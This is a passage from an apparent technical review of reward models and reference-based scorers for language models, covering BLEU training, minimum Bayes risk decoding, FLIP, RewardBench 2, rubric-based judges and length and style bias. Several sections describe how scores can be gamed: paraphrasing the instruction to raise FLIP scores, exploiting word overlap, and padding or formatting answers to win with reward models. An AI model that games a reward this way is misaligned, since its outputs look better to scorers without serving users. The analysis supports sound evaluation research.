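| 1 | 72% | 72% |
| 2 | 80% | 73% |
| 5 | 90% | 74% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

On this reading, a hundred more references of the same kind would add less than one point. The starting value is uncertain because the set of five included Gemini's references, which reached only 69.5% on their own. Starting from 70% instead of 72% lowers the implied correlation to 0.56, but the limit as references are added rises only to 76%.

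BLEU pools its references, whereas the calculation assumes that it averages its scores over them. For each n-gram, BLEU takes the highest count in any one reference, and for the brevity penalty it uses the reference closest in length to the answer. An answer can therefore collect matches from several incompatible texts. Take the two earlier references for thanking a colleague, "Write her a short note by hand" and "Take him out for coffee on Friday". The nonsensical answer "Take her a short coffee by Friday" shares four of its seven words with the first reference and three with the second, so its average single-word precision is one half. With pooling it is 1, because every word occurs in at least one reference. Longer n-grams limit this effect but don't remove it. Extra references can raise the precision of bad answers as well as good ones, and pooling may lose some of the information that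 averaging would keep.

Disagreement between people also reduces the possible gain. Suppose each recorded voter sides with the majority 80% of the time, so no scorer can match more than 80% of the votes. BLEU's 72% with one reference would then mean that it picked the majority's choice 87% of the time. Five independent references would raise that to over 99%, so agreement with the recorded votes would rise to almost 80%, instead of 90%.

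The assumed 80% is reasonable because it implies a kappa of 0.36, close to the 0.34 measured when two annotators compared other answers for the same paper. The true ceiling can't be much lower than 80%, since the reward models reached about 77%. Noisy votes therefore explain much of the gap between 74% and 90%, but probably not all of it.

Chang and colleagues did not measure how often different references led to the same error. A simple test would be to score every pair against each reference separately, count the shared errors, and compare the average of the five scores with pooled BLEU. If averaging did much better, pooling would be the cause. If it did no better, developers should look for more varied references or a different kind of scorer. In the same study, averaging BLEU with a reward model's score gave higher agreement than either alone, even with a single reference.

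### Training a model on BLEU

Chang and colleagues next used BLEU to train models. Their method, BLEUBERI, uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight answers to an instruction, a scorer rates them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. BLEUBERI used BLEU with one reference as the scorer. For comparison, they also trained the same models with the 8-billion-parameter reward model as the scorer.

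The researchers trained the model on 5,000 instructions, mostly for writing tasks, which they chose from a pool of 50,000 because the untrained model's answers to them had the lowest BLEU scores. The references came with the dataset, and people had written 45.2% of those in the pool. The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the references.

The table gives the average result on four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The last column shows results for supervised fine-tuning for 1,250 steps, the same number as in the two GRPO runs.

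| Starting model | Before training | GRPO with BLEU | GRPO with reward model | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, 1,250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 44.6 | 45.9 | 40.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 33.8 | 36.2 | 32.2 | 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 33.2 | 32.1 |

BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on the larger Qwen model and 2.4 points on the smaller one, and was slightly ahead on Llama. The paper presents this as evidence that BLEU can replace a reward model in training. But fine-tuning on the same references for as many steps (last column) did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and equally well on Llama. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the content of good references, however the model learns it. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement, so GRPO itself wasn't responsible for the gain.

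Training against a single reference might push a model towards one way of writing. On the creative tasks in the WildBench benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 66.7 after training with BLEU and 67.2 after training with the reward model. These scores are weak evidence about variety, because a judge that marks one answer at a time can't detect whether a model has started to give everyone the same kind of story.

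The choice of reference writer affected training less predictably than the agreement results would suggest. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 instructions, training on Claude's references gave an average score of 42.4, compared with 41.9 for references from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Gemini's references gave 34.6, hardly above the untrained model's 34.3. Length may again be the cause, since Gemini's references averaged 670 tokens and the training set-up cut answers off at 512. Across five reference models, the correlation between agreement with people and the trained model's performance was only 0.34. With five data points, that is very weak evidence that references that are better for judging are also better for training.

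Chang and colleagues also checked facts with VeriScore, a tool that extracts the factual claims from an answer and looks for support in web search results. Its score reflects both the share of claims that are supported and whether the answer contains enough supported claims.

| Questions | Fine-tuning, one pass | GRPO with reward model | GRPO with BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA (200 questions) | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
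| LongFact (100) | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
| AskHistorians (100) | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

On FreshQA, the model trained with BLEU did as well as the one trained with the reward model. Its answers were about half as long, and a larger share of their claims had support (63.9% compared with 56.0%). On the other two sets, it did a few points better. These results fit the idea that the references supply facts, though a few points on 100 questions are weak evidence.

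VeriScore also has limits. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, all three models named Kane Tanaka, but each gave a different birth date. In the BLEU-trained model's answer, VeriScore accepted the claim that she was the oldest living person but rejected the claim that she was still alive. It also credited the answer for stating that she had lived through both world wars, which the question did not ask about.

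An overlap score is easy to exploit, so two of the paper's co-authors also compared the two GRPO models' outputs on 120 prompts. They had not seen the outputs before and did not know which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer to be at least as good in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. They preferred the reward-trained model's answer in the remaining 32.5% and 47.5%. The study rules out a collapse in quality, but it is too small to show that the two models are equally good.

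### Other samples as references

Without a stronger model, a developer can sample several answers from one model and compare them with each other. Best-of-N, the usual way to choose among samples, scores each one on its own. For an instruction x and candidates y₁ to y_N:

best-of-N choice = the yᵢ with the highest u(x, yᵢ)

Here u is a reference-free scorer, such as a reward model. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method that researchers had already used in machine translation, replaces u with a reference-based scorer s. Every candidate takes a turn as the reference:

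minimum Bayes risk choice = the yᵢ with the highest (1/N) × Σⱼ s(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding takes its name from decision theory. The ideal answer is unknown, so the method treats the model's samples as guesses at it and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss against those guesses. In practice, this is the candidate most similar on average to the others.

Suppose a model suggests four ways to thank a colleague. ROUGE-L F1 gives these averages when it compares each suggestion with the other three:

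| Candidate | Average ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|
| Write her a short note by hand | 0.53 |
| Write her a note by hand | 0.49 |
| Write her a short card | 0.40 |
| Take him out for lunch on Friday | 0 |

The method picks the first candidate. The lunch suggestion may be just as good, but the method can't choose it because no other sample resembles it. Favouring typical answers is useful when unusual ones are usually mistakes, as with factual questions that a model usually gets right. For open-ended instructions, it means the most typical answer is chosen over an original one. If most samples contain the same false claim, the method will also favour an answer that repeats it, because no outside model provides better information.

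*Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk* (Wu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) tested minimum Bayes risk decoding on instruction-following with five Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Each model wrote 30 candidates per instruction. One of the scorers was Prometheus-2-7B, a language model trained to judge answers. It can work with or without a reference, so the researchers could use it for both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk decoding.

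The table shows the average change compared with greedy decoding, in which a model always takes the most probable next token. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. Its score is how often an LLM judge, here GPT-4o, prefers the model's answer to GPT-4's, with a correction for length. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| How the final answer was chosen | AlpacaEval 2.0, percentage points | MT-Bench, points |
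|---|---|---|
| Longest candidate | −3.5 | −0.04 |
| Embedding similarity, other samples as references | −1.4 | +0.03 |
| ROUGE, other samples as references | +1.3 | +0.11 |
| BERTScore, other samples as references | +1.5 | +0.08 |
| Prometheus, best-of-N without a reference | +1.7 | +0.13 |
| Prometheus, other samples as references | +3.6 | +0.28 |

ROUGE and BERTScore improved the model almost as much as a trained judge that scored each candidate on its own, even though they don't use the instruction and the references came from the same model. Embedding similarity reduced the win rate on AlpacaEval. Wu and colleagues suspect that a single vector can't distinguish answers that are close in meaning, which matches what Krishnappa and colleagues saw on Reddit questions.

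Prometheus gained twice as much when it had the other samples as references. The effect was largest with Llama-3-70B as the judge, which raised MT-Bench scores by 0.06 in best-of-N and by 0.41 with sampled references. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. Judges may be better at comparing an answer with a reference than at rating it alone, or the benefit may come from averaging 29 or 30 ratings per candidate instead of using one, so that mistakes partly cancel. Having the judge rate each candidate 30 times without a reference would help separate the two explanations.

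These results are dated, since the models and judges are from 2024 or earlier. Wu and colleagues also left scalar reward models out of the main comparison because they can't take a reference, so the results don't show that sampled references beat them.

Comparing all 30 candidates with one another takes 870 judgements per instruction, while best-of-N takes 30. The difference hardly matters for ROUGE, but an LLM judge needs far more compute. The gains levelled off at about 20 candidates. To avoid these comparisons after training, the researchers used the method to pick the best and worst of 12 samples and trained models on these pairs with DPO. After three rounds, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 8.2% to 15.3% with greedy decoding. Choosing the pairs by best-of-N instead raised it to 12.8%. The largest improvements were in open-ended writing, although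 writing tasks also dominated the training data.

### Guessing the instruction from the answer

Many good answers can fit one open-ended instruction, but far fewer instructions fit a given answer. For example, two barbecue invitations may share hardly any words, yet anyone who reads either one can roughly guess the instruction.

Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, turned this into a scorer called FLIP, published in February 2026. A language model receives only the answer, with a request to infer the one instruction most likely to have produced it. A word-overlap score then compares this guess x′ with the real instruction x:

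score = F1(x, x′)

Here F1 counts matching single words after the program lowercases the text and removes punctuation and articles. The method needs no reference answer and no training on preferences, but it depends on a similarity metric.

Suppose a model reads the first barbecue message and guesses that the instruction was "Write a friendly message inviting neighbours to a barbecue on Saturday at six". Excluding articles, the guess has 11 words and the real instruction has 16. They share ten words, so the F1 score is 0.74. An answer about garden furniture would lead to a very different guess and a much lower score. But a 70-word invitation could lead to the same guess as a 30-word one, and both would score 0.74 even though the longer one breaks the 40-word limit.

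Wang and colleagues tested FLIP on 1,313 items from RewardBench 2, where a scorer has to pick the best of four answers and random choice is right 25% of the time. They used 13 language models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, each as both a FLIP scorer and an ordinary LLM judge. The judges rated each answer, compared answers in pairs, or ranked all four at once. The table shows averages over the 13 models.

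| Type of item | FLIP | Best of the three judging methods |
|---|---|---|
| Focus (on-topic answers to general requests) | 59.6% | 27.3% |
| Factuality | 27.9% | 20.0% |
| Precise instruction-following | 23.3% | 18.0% |
| Mathematics | 27.2% | 21.2% |
| Average | 34.5% | 21.0% |

The paper reports that FLIP improves on LLM judges by an average of 79.6%, but this is a relative gain over very weak judges. Outside the Focus items, FLIP stayed within three points of random choice. It scored below 25% on precise instruction-following, which includes constraints like the word limit.

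The judges scored below 25% partly because ties and wrongly formatted outputs counted as errors. A small model that rates four answers from 1 to 10 will often give two of them the same score. FLIP's word-overlap scores take many more values, so they tie less often. Some of FLIP's lead therefore comes from producing usable scores more often rather than from better judgement.

The advantage also shrinks as the judges improve. Six larger models, with 12 to 32 billion parameters, averaged 70.3% on Focus items with FLIP and 47.3% with the best judging method. But in mathematics the best judging method led by 36.1% to 26.3%, and on factuality by 32.9% to 27.9%. With GPT-4.1, the two approaches were almost equal even on Focus items, at 75.0% for FLIP and 73.4% for judging. Wang and colleagues excluded trained reward models because those need preference data, so the study doesn't show whether FLIP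 is better than a scalar reward model of the same size, which most developers would otherwise use.

Simple word overlap, measured by F1, was the best way to compare the guess with the instruction. In a test where four Qwen3 models made the guesses, F1 averaged 37.4%, BERTScore 36.1%, BLEU 34.9% and embedding similarity 27.7%. Instructions are short, and a single word can change what they ask for. "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings, but a travel plan for one is useless to somebody visiting the other.

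FLIP worked slightly better than an LLM judge as a training signal. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on 12,000 real user prompts and tested it on five benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, science and explicit constraints. When Qwen3-4B was the scorer, training raised the average benchmark score from 62.3 to 64.9 with FLIP and to 64.1 with judging. All five benchmarks have answers or constraints that a program can check, so they don't measure whether the model got better at open-ended requests.

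FLIP's main weakness is that it can detect whether an answer is on topic but has little basis for choosing between two that are. For example, a warm invitation and a dull one lead to the same guess at the instruction. Longer answers contain more clues to the instruction, while a one-word answer such as "Paris" fits countless questions. When a model ought to refuse a request, an answer that complies wrongly scores higher than a refusal because it reveals more of the instruction. The researchers left refusals and one-word answers out of their tests.

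Restating the request can also raise an answer's score. When Wang and colleagues inserted a paraphrase of the instruction into a bad answer, FLIP's accuracy fell, though it still did better than the small judges under comparable attacks. They argue that such restatements are rare and that a simple filter can catch exact copies. That may be true of ordinary answers, but training a model to maximise this score would directly reward repeating the question in new words.

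## Explicit constraints and facts that reward models misjudge

Reward models often give the highest score to an answer that exceeds a word limit, uses a forbidden word or makes a false claim, even though they receive the instruction as input and could in principle detect these errors. This happens mainly because of how people label the training data and how little information a single number can convey.

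### A better-written answer that breaks one rule

Suppose a user asks for a barbecue invitation with four constraints. It must give the day and time (Saturday at six), stay under 40 words, ask for a reply by Thursday, and avoid the word "party". Two models reply:

- Plain answer: "Barbecue in our garden on Saturday at six. All neighbours are invited. Tell us by Thursday if you are coming."
- Lively answer: "Summer is short, so let's make a party of it! Join us round the barbecue on Saturday at six, and let us know by Thursday so nobody goes hungry."

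| Constraint | Plain answer | Lively answer |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday at six | Met | Met |
| Under 40 words | Met (20 words) | Met (29 words) |
| Reply by Thursday | Met | Met |
| No "party" | Met | Broken |

Many voters would choose the lively answer, either because they overlook the forbidden word or because they don't mind it. Suppose that when two answers are otherwise equally good, people choose the one without the forbidden word 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that is a score gap of ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. If the warmer tone adds 0.90, the lively answer scores 0.70 higher, and the model predicts that 67% of people will prefer it. The model may be predicting the vote correctly, but it gives the higher score to the answer that broke the instruction.

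The problem is worse when few training pairs test a constraint. Suppose voters choose the compliant answer 90% of the time, but only one training pair in 100 has a forbidden word in exactly one answer. A reward model that ignores forbidden words has an average loss of 0.69 on those pairs, compared with 0.33 for the best possible prediction. Over the whole dataset, the difference is less than 0.004, so learning the rule barely reduces the loss. The real share of such pairs varies between datasets, and developers can raise it by creating pairs in which only one answer passes a check.

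The single number also doesn't show why the model made a mistake. If the lively answer scores 0.70 higher, a developer can't tell whether the model failed to detect the forbidden word or detected it but gave more weight to tone. The developer therefore doesn't know whether to improve the model's detection or change its weighting.

### Scores on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2, released in June 2025, to measure such skills separately. It has 1,865 instructions in six categories, and about 70% of the instructions are previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of the categories, the scorer has to rank the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth category, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It tests whether a scorer ranks all the correct answers above the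 wrong ones without strongly favouring one correct answer over the others.

For precise instruction-following, the researchers added a constraint to each of 160 requests, such as answering without the letter "u" or ending every sentence with an emoji. A program picked out one answer that obeyed the constraint and three that didn't. All four came from the same language model, which keeps their general quality similar. The researchers also dropped constraints that tended to ruin the text, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

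Each of the 475 factuality items has four answers, three of which contain mistakes. Some mistakes occurred naturally, and others came from models prompted to insert subtle errors. One answer about cricket, for example, includes an invented "bat-smacking bonus". GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each judged which answer was accurate, and the researchers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed.

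| Scorer | Type | Precise instructions | Factuality | Mathematics | Safety | Focus (staying on topic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar reward model | 66.3% | 84.6% | 77.6% | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | Scalar reward model | 41.9% | 74.1% | 69.9% | 96.4% | 90.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, 27 billion | Scalar reward model | 40.3% | 73.7% | 70.5% | 94.2% | 93.2% |
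| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LLM judge | 61.9% | 75.5% | 89.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | LLM judge | 41.9% | 82.7% | 74.9% | 89.5% | 86.2% |

Every scorer in the table did worst on precise instructions. A score of 41.9% is less than a quarter of the way from guessing (25%) to perfect accuracy. With only 160 items, each percentage has a standard error of nearly four points, but the gap to the other categories is far larger. The best reward model almost never ranked an off-topic answer first, yet it misjudged a third of the items in which all four answers were on topic and three broke a rule.

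Factuality scores look much better, but they may overstate how well reward models detect everyday errors. When Malik and colleagues varied how they built the test set, it was hardest when all its errors occurred naturally. The labels also depend on two language models without access to sources, so any misconception both models share ends up in the labels.

The researchers also trained their own reward models, which helps separate the causes. The table shows four based on Llama 3.1 Instruct. The Tulu dataset has 270,000 preferences, all labelled by GPT-4o, and the Skywork dataset has 80,000 from several existing collections.

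| Size of reward model | Training data | Precise instructions | Factuality | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | Skywork | 38.1% | 62.5% | 92.3% |
| 8 billion | Tulu | 45.0% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 8 billion | Both | 44.4% | 74.3% | 90.7% |
| 70 billion | Both | 41.9% | 81.3% | 86.5% |

The larger model scored seven points higher on facts but no higher on precise instructions. This may be because judging facts requires knowledge, which larger models have more of, while judging constraints requires consistent checking, which neither dataset trained the models to do well. Changing the data raised the factuality score by 13 points. Some of that gain may not be real, because GPT-4o labelled the Tulu preferences and also helped decide which test answers were accurate.

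Scalar reward models seem to have made little progress on the benchmark since then. In a comparison published with *Skill-RM* (June 2026), Skywork-Reward-V2 still had the highest average of the existing scorers, an unchanged 84.1%. A Stanford database with results for Malik and colleagues' benchmark covers 188 systems and doesn't class the benchmark as saturated.

LLM judges have improved more than reward models. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reran the precise instructions with newer models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 79.4% and GPT-5-mini 71.3%, compared with 64.4% for Skywork-Reward-V2.

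### Several constraints at once

Real instructions often contain more than the one added rule that RewardBench 2 tests. IF-RewardBench, published in March 2026, has 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. The instructions come from real users, 14 earlier benchmarks and a language model that added constraints to simple requests. Some are single requests, some depend on earlier turns of a conversation, and some include a system prompt, in which a developer sets rules for the model.

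For each instruction, one of 16 language models wrote eight answers. Programs checked the constraints for which the original benchmarks supplied code, and two people independently checked the rest. The answers met 74.6% of the constraints.

An answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. By this rule, the plain invitation is better than the lively one. If the lively invitation had met all four constraints except the ban on "party", and the plain one had omitted only the deadline, neither would count as better and the benchmark would leave the pair out.

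The study has two tests. In constraint assessment, a judge receives a checklist of constraints and decides whether an answer meets each one. In overall assessment, a scorer sees only the instruction and the answers, which is the only format that suits the reward models. The table gives Kendall's tau between each scorer's ranking and the correct one.

| Scorer | Type | With checklist | Without checklist |
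|---|---|---|---|
| People | | 0.755 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | LLM judge | 0.609 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Flash | LLM judge | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | LLM judge | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | LLM judge | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | Scalar reward model | Not applicable | 0.133 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Scalar reward model | Not applicable | 0.124 |
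| RRM-32B | Generative reward model | Not applicable | 0.072 |

A tau of 0.133 means that the best reward model ordered about 57 in 100 pairs correctly, compared with about 76 for Gemini 3 Flash without a checklist. People had the checklist, so their result is not a fair comparison for the reward models.

These results are low partly because the benchmark removes the clues that reward models usually rely on. The better answer was longer in only 49.4% of pairs. Annotators also removed pairs whose answers differed greatly in style and pairs in which the answer that broke more constraints was better written. The benchmark therefore isolates one skill, and a reward model that fails at it can still be useful for judging tone or helpfulness.

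Conflicting instructions account for some of the errors. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt come from a collection in which the developer's rules often contradict the user's request, and the benchmark treats the developer's rules as binding. On these instructions, Skywork-Reward-V2 had a tau of −0.489 and GLM-4.6 had −0.568, so both usually gave a higher rank to the answer that obeyed the user. But Skywork-Reward-V2 reached only 0.153 on single requests, which have no such conflict.

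The results by constraint type are for LLM judges, because a reward model does not score constraints individually. The judges did best on numerical and format constraints and worst on style and situation, such as whether a message suits its audience. They also struggled when one requirement depended on the result of another, or when a condition determined which requirement applied.

Judges are better at confirming that an answer meets a constraint than at finding violations. Gemini 3 Pro scored an F1 of 0.91 on constraints that answers met and 0.68 on those they broke, compared with 0.92 and 0.74 for people. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 0.80 and 0.15. When answers meet three-quarters of the constraints, a judge that approves almost everything can still reach about 75% accuracy.

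Weak ranking did less harm in practice than expected from the correlations. Wen and colleagues had each scorer choose the best of eight answers to each of 300 new instructions. GPT-5-mini's choices met 85.7% of their constraints, and Skywork-Reward-V2's met 81.7%. All eight answers to an instruction came from one model, so they may often have broken the same constraints, which would leave little to gain from a better choice.

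### Checking constraints with code

Word limits and forbidden words are better checked by a program than by a learned scorer. If an invitation is limited to 40 words and must not contain "party", a program can count the words, search for "party", and return 1 or 0 for each check. It gives the same result every time, however charming the invitation is.

A person or a language model still has to turn the user's wording into a precise rule. A search for the letters "party" would reject "third-party insurance" and miss "parties". A word count depends on whether "get-together" is one word or two. A search for "Thursday" would accept "We're away until Thursday", even though it doesn't ask anyone to reply.

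Wen and colleagues describe two kinds of constraint that look mechanical but that simple programs can't check reliably. If the user wants ten titles of at most eight words each, the program must first separate the titles from any introduction or commentary. If the user wants every adjective that expresses a feeling in bold, the program can find the bold text but can't reliably tell which adjectives qualify.

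Checking constraints with code also doesn't measure quality. The text "Saturday six Thursday" would pass simple checks for all four constraints on the barbecue invitation. A developer therefore needs another scorer to compare the answers that pass.

### Checklists and their weights

A checklist extends the same idea to constraints that need judgement. A person or language model breaks the instruction into n constraints, and code or an LLM judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Wen and colleagues compute the score as:

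r = (1/n) × Σₖ jₖ

Here jₖ is 1 if the answer meets constraint k and 0 if it doesn't. The plain invitation scores 4/4, or 1, and the lively one 3/4, or 0.75. Unlike a scalar reward, this score comes with a list of failures that a developer can verify.

The formula gives every constraint the same weight, which can hide a decisive failure. Suppose a parent asks for a lunchbox recipe for a child with a nut allergy. The recipe must be vegetarian and under 200 words, with the ingredients first and the steps numbered.

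| Constraint | Recipe with ground almonds | Nut-free recipe |
|---|---|---|
| No nuts | 0 | 1 |
| Vegetarian | 1 | 1 |
| Under 200 words | 1 | 0 |
| Ingredients first | 1 | 0 |
| Numbered steps | 1 | 1 |
| Score with equal weights | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score with a weight of 5 for "no nuts" | 0.44 | 0.78 |

With equal weights, the recipe that could harm the child scores higher. Giving "no nuts" a weight of 5 and the others a weight of 1 reverses the order. IF-RewardBench can't reveal this problem because it excludes pairs like this one, where each recipe meets a constraint that the other misses. In the pairs it includes, any positive weights rank the answers correctly if the individual verdicts are right.

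Even experts find it hard to choose the weights. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 sets of weighted criteria that experts wrote for two benchmarks of professional and computer tasks. In ten, more of the score depended on requirements that an expert panel considered less essential.

An alternative is to reject any answer that breaks an essential constraint. This protects the child in the example, but one false alarm by the judge then eliminates a good answer. Binary verdicts also ignore how badly an answer breaks a constraint. A recipe of 201 words and one of 900 both get 0 for length, although most parents would hardly notice that the first was too long.

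### Reward models that write the criteria first

Writing a checklist by hand for every instruction is too expensive for training. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write a rubric, or list of criteria, and a second to compare two answers using it. The rubric contains hard rules, drawn from explicit requirements in the instruction, and principles, which cover broader qualities such as clear reasoning.

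The researchers created training data by giving GPT-4.1-mini an instruction with a preferred and a rejected answer, and having it write a rubric that would explain the preference. Another language model then judged the answers with the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric only if the verdict matched the original preference. At test time, the rubric writer sees only the instruction, so it can't tailor the criteria to either answer.

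In one example, a user asked for a vivid description of a character in fewer than two paragraphs. One answer was a single paragraph, and the other was longer. Two generative reward models chose the longer answer, one of them after wrongly stating that both answers were within the limit. Liu and colleagues' model, Rubric-RM, listed the limit as a hard rule and correctly chose the shorter answer because the longer one broke that rule.

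Across ten sets of test pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-RM averaged 70.1%, compared with 61.7% for the best of the other generative models of similar size. The paper's abstract reports this 8.4-point gain as 8.4%. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised the average to 73.0%.

However, the comparison left out scalar reward models. On the precise instructions in RewardBench 2, Rubric-RM scored 34.4%, or 40.0% with voting, well below the 66.3% that Malik and colleagues measured for the scalar Skywork-Reward-V2. The formats may not be equivalent, because a model that compares two answers at a time may have to pick the right one in three separate comparisons, and random guessing would get all three right only 12.5% of the time.

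Rubric-RM did better as a source of training data. Liu and colleagues used it to choose preferred answers for training Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, and compared the result with published figures for a Skywork reward model. IFEval uses code to check explicit constraints, while the general score averages two benchmarks in which LLM judges compare answers.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | General score |
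|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 77.3 | 41.0 |
| DPO with Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 47.9 |
| DPO with Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 48.6 |

Training with the Skywork model raised the general score by almost seven points but slightly lowered compliance with explicit constraints, as measured by IFEval. Training with the rubric-based model improved both. The IFEval differences are small, and the Skywork figures come from another research group, so slight variations in set-up could have contributed to them.

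Later work suggests that the quality of the rubric matters more than having one. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) presents a method for learning better criteria. The method scored 81.9% on RewardBench 2's precise instructions, compared with 64.1% for the scalar Skywork model, but 72.4% on safety, where Skywork scored 96.7%. Averaged over three general benchmarks, a plain LLM judge scored 87.0, while a judge that wrote its own rubrics without special training scored 78.5. Poor criteria can therefore make a judge perform worse than it would with none.

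Generated rubrics often leave out important criteria and include irrelevant ones. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics from several methods, including OpenRubrics, with human-written ones. The OpenRubrics rubrics averaged more than 13 criteria, many of them spurious, and still missed nearly half of the critical constraints. Under equal weights, an answer that breaks one decisive rule out of 13 loses less than 8% of its score. Even the method with the best coverage, which started from general human-written criteria, found only 53.8% of what the human rubrics contained.

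Training can reduce these errors. *C2* (2026) compared 80 rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B with 80 from a trained version. Researchers labelled them without knowing which model had written each. Training cut the share of rubrics that omitted key constraints from 21.3% to 10.0%, and the share with irrelevant criteria from 26.3% to 12.5%. The share that relied on vague questions such as "Is it accurate?" fell from 33.8% to 5.0%.

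The filter that Liu and colleagues used can discard correct rubrics. If the voters in a dataset preferred the lively barbecue invitation, a rubric that enforced the ban on "party" would disagree with them, and the filter would remove it. They avoided this problem in one part of their data, where programs decided which answer was better. Elsewhere, as they acknowledge, rubrics can inherit the biases of the preferences and models that produced them.

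### Checking facts against a source

A rubric can require an answer to be accurate without helping the judge check whether it is. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a rubric with no factual check that gave a poor answer full reward. Adding a criterion for the missing fact corrected the score. But the OpenRubrics prompt for writing rubrics forbids principles that mention particular names, numbers or events, because the principles should apply to any subject. A principle can therefore require accurate dates without stating the correct ones.

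A scalar reward model also has difficulty checking facts. Suppose a user asks when a local bridge opened, and an answer confidently gives 1913 instead of 1931. If the model didn't learn the date in training, it can't detect the error from the answer alone. Given a reference answer with the correct date, a scorer only has to notice that the two dates differ, a much easier task that a small language model can often do.

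A reference answer helps check a claim only if it covers that claim. If a response adds that a famous engineer designed the bridge, a reference that gives only the date doesn't help. Lyu and colleagues found that a human-written reference raised an LLM judge's agreement with people on closed questions but lowered it on fact checking.

The models that Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU in 2025 did at least about as well on factual questions as those trained with a reward model, possibly because references can also supply facts during training. That result doesn't measure how much a reference would improve a reward model's judgments.

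Tools such as VeriScore search for evidence to support each claim in an answer, so they can check claims that the writer of a reference answer didn't anticipate. But a search can fail to find support for an obscure true claim or return an outdated page, so a lack of support is weaker evidence of an error than a contradiction.

Another example from Liu and colleagues shows why a rubric can't replace this search. A user asked whether capturing carbon dioxide from the air was a good investment, and wanted a quotation from a recent source with its publication date. One answer quoted a BloombergNEF report dated 16 May 2024. Two generative reward models preferred the other answer, at least one of them after wrongly marking the BloombergNEF answer as undated. Rubric-RM chose the BloombergNEF answer, and the paper presents this as robustness to invented citations. But its rubric required only a quotation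 and a date. An invented report with a plausible date would have met both criteria, and only looking up the report could have shown that it didn't exist.

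## Length, style and model-family bias, and the effect of optimising a score

A reward model that fails to penalise a broken word limit may still respond strongly to an answer's length, layout and apparent confidence. Most instructions don't ask for any of these features, but the features help predict which answer people choose, and a reward model learns whatever helps with that prediction.

### How preference data teach shortcuts

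In the 889 Arena votes that Chang and colleagues used, the longer answer won 65.1% of the time. Suppose a developer trained a reward model on votes like these, and it learned only to score the longer answer 0.62 higher, which is ln(0.651/0.349). Its average loss would fall from 0.693, the value for guessing, to 0.647. That reduction of 0.046 is more than ten times what the model could achieve by learning to detect forbidden words in the earlier example, because almost every pair differs in length but few pairs in that example tested the rule.

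Length can be a clue to quality, since longer answers often cover more of the question. But if the more complete answers in a dataset are usually the longer ones, the labels can't show whether people wanted completeness or length. Headings, bullet points and a confident tone raise the same problem, because they often accompany good writing.

The shortcut fails when an answer has the feature but not the quality, such as a barbecue invitation padded with three sentences about the weather. A reward model can learn the difference only from pairs in which the answer with the feature is not the better one, such as a long, padded answer paired with a short, complete one. Ordinary preference data contain relatively few such pairs.

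### Style against substance

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a test with 1,327 prompts in chat, safety, mathematics and programming, each with a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote most of the answers, and the researchers produced three versions of each: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. In chat, the concise answers averaged 40 tokens and the formatted ones more than 400.

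Each version of the right answer is compared with each version of the wrong answer, which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The table groups these comparisons by which answer had the more elaborate style and shows the average accuracy for each group. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Right answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
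| Nemotron-Reward, 340 billion | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| BTRM-Qwen2, 7 billion | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
| SOLAR-Instruct, 10.7 billion | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Skywork-Reward had the highest overall average among nearly 40 models. It often scored the correct answer above the wrong one when their styles matched, but changing the style alone moved its accuracy by 42 points. SOLAR had the opposite bias and was more accurate when the wrong answer was more elaborate.

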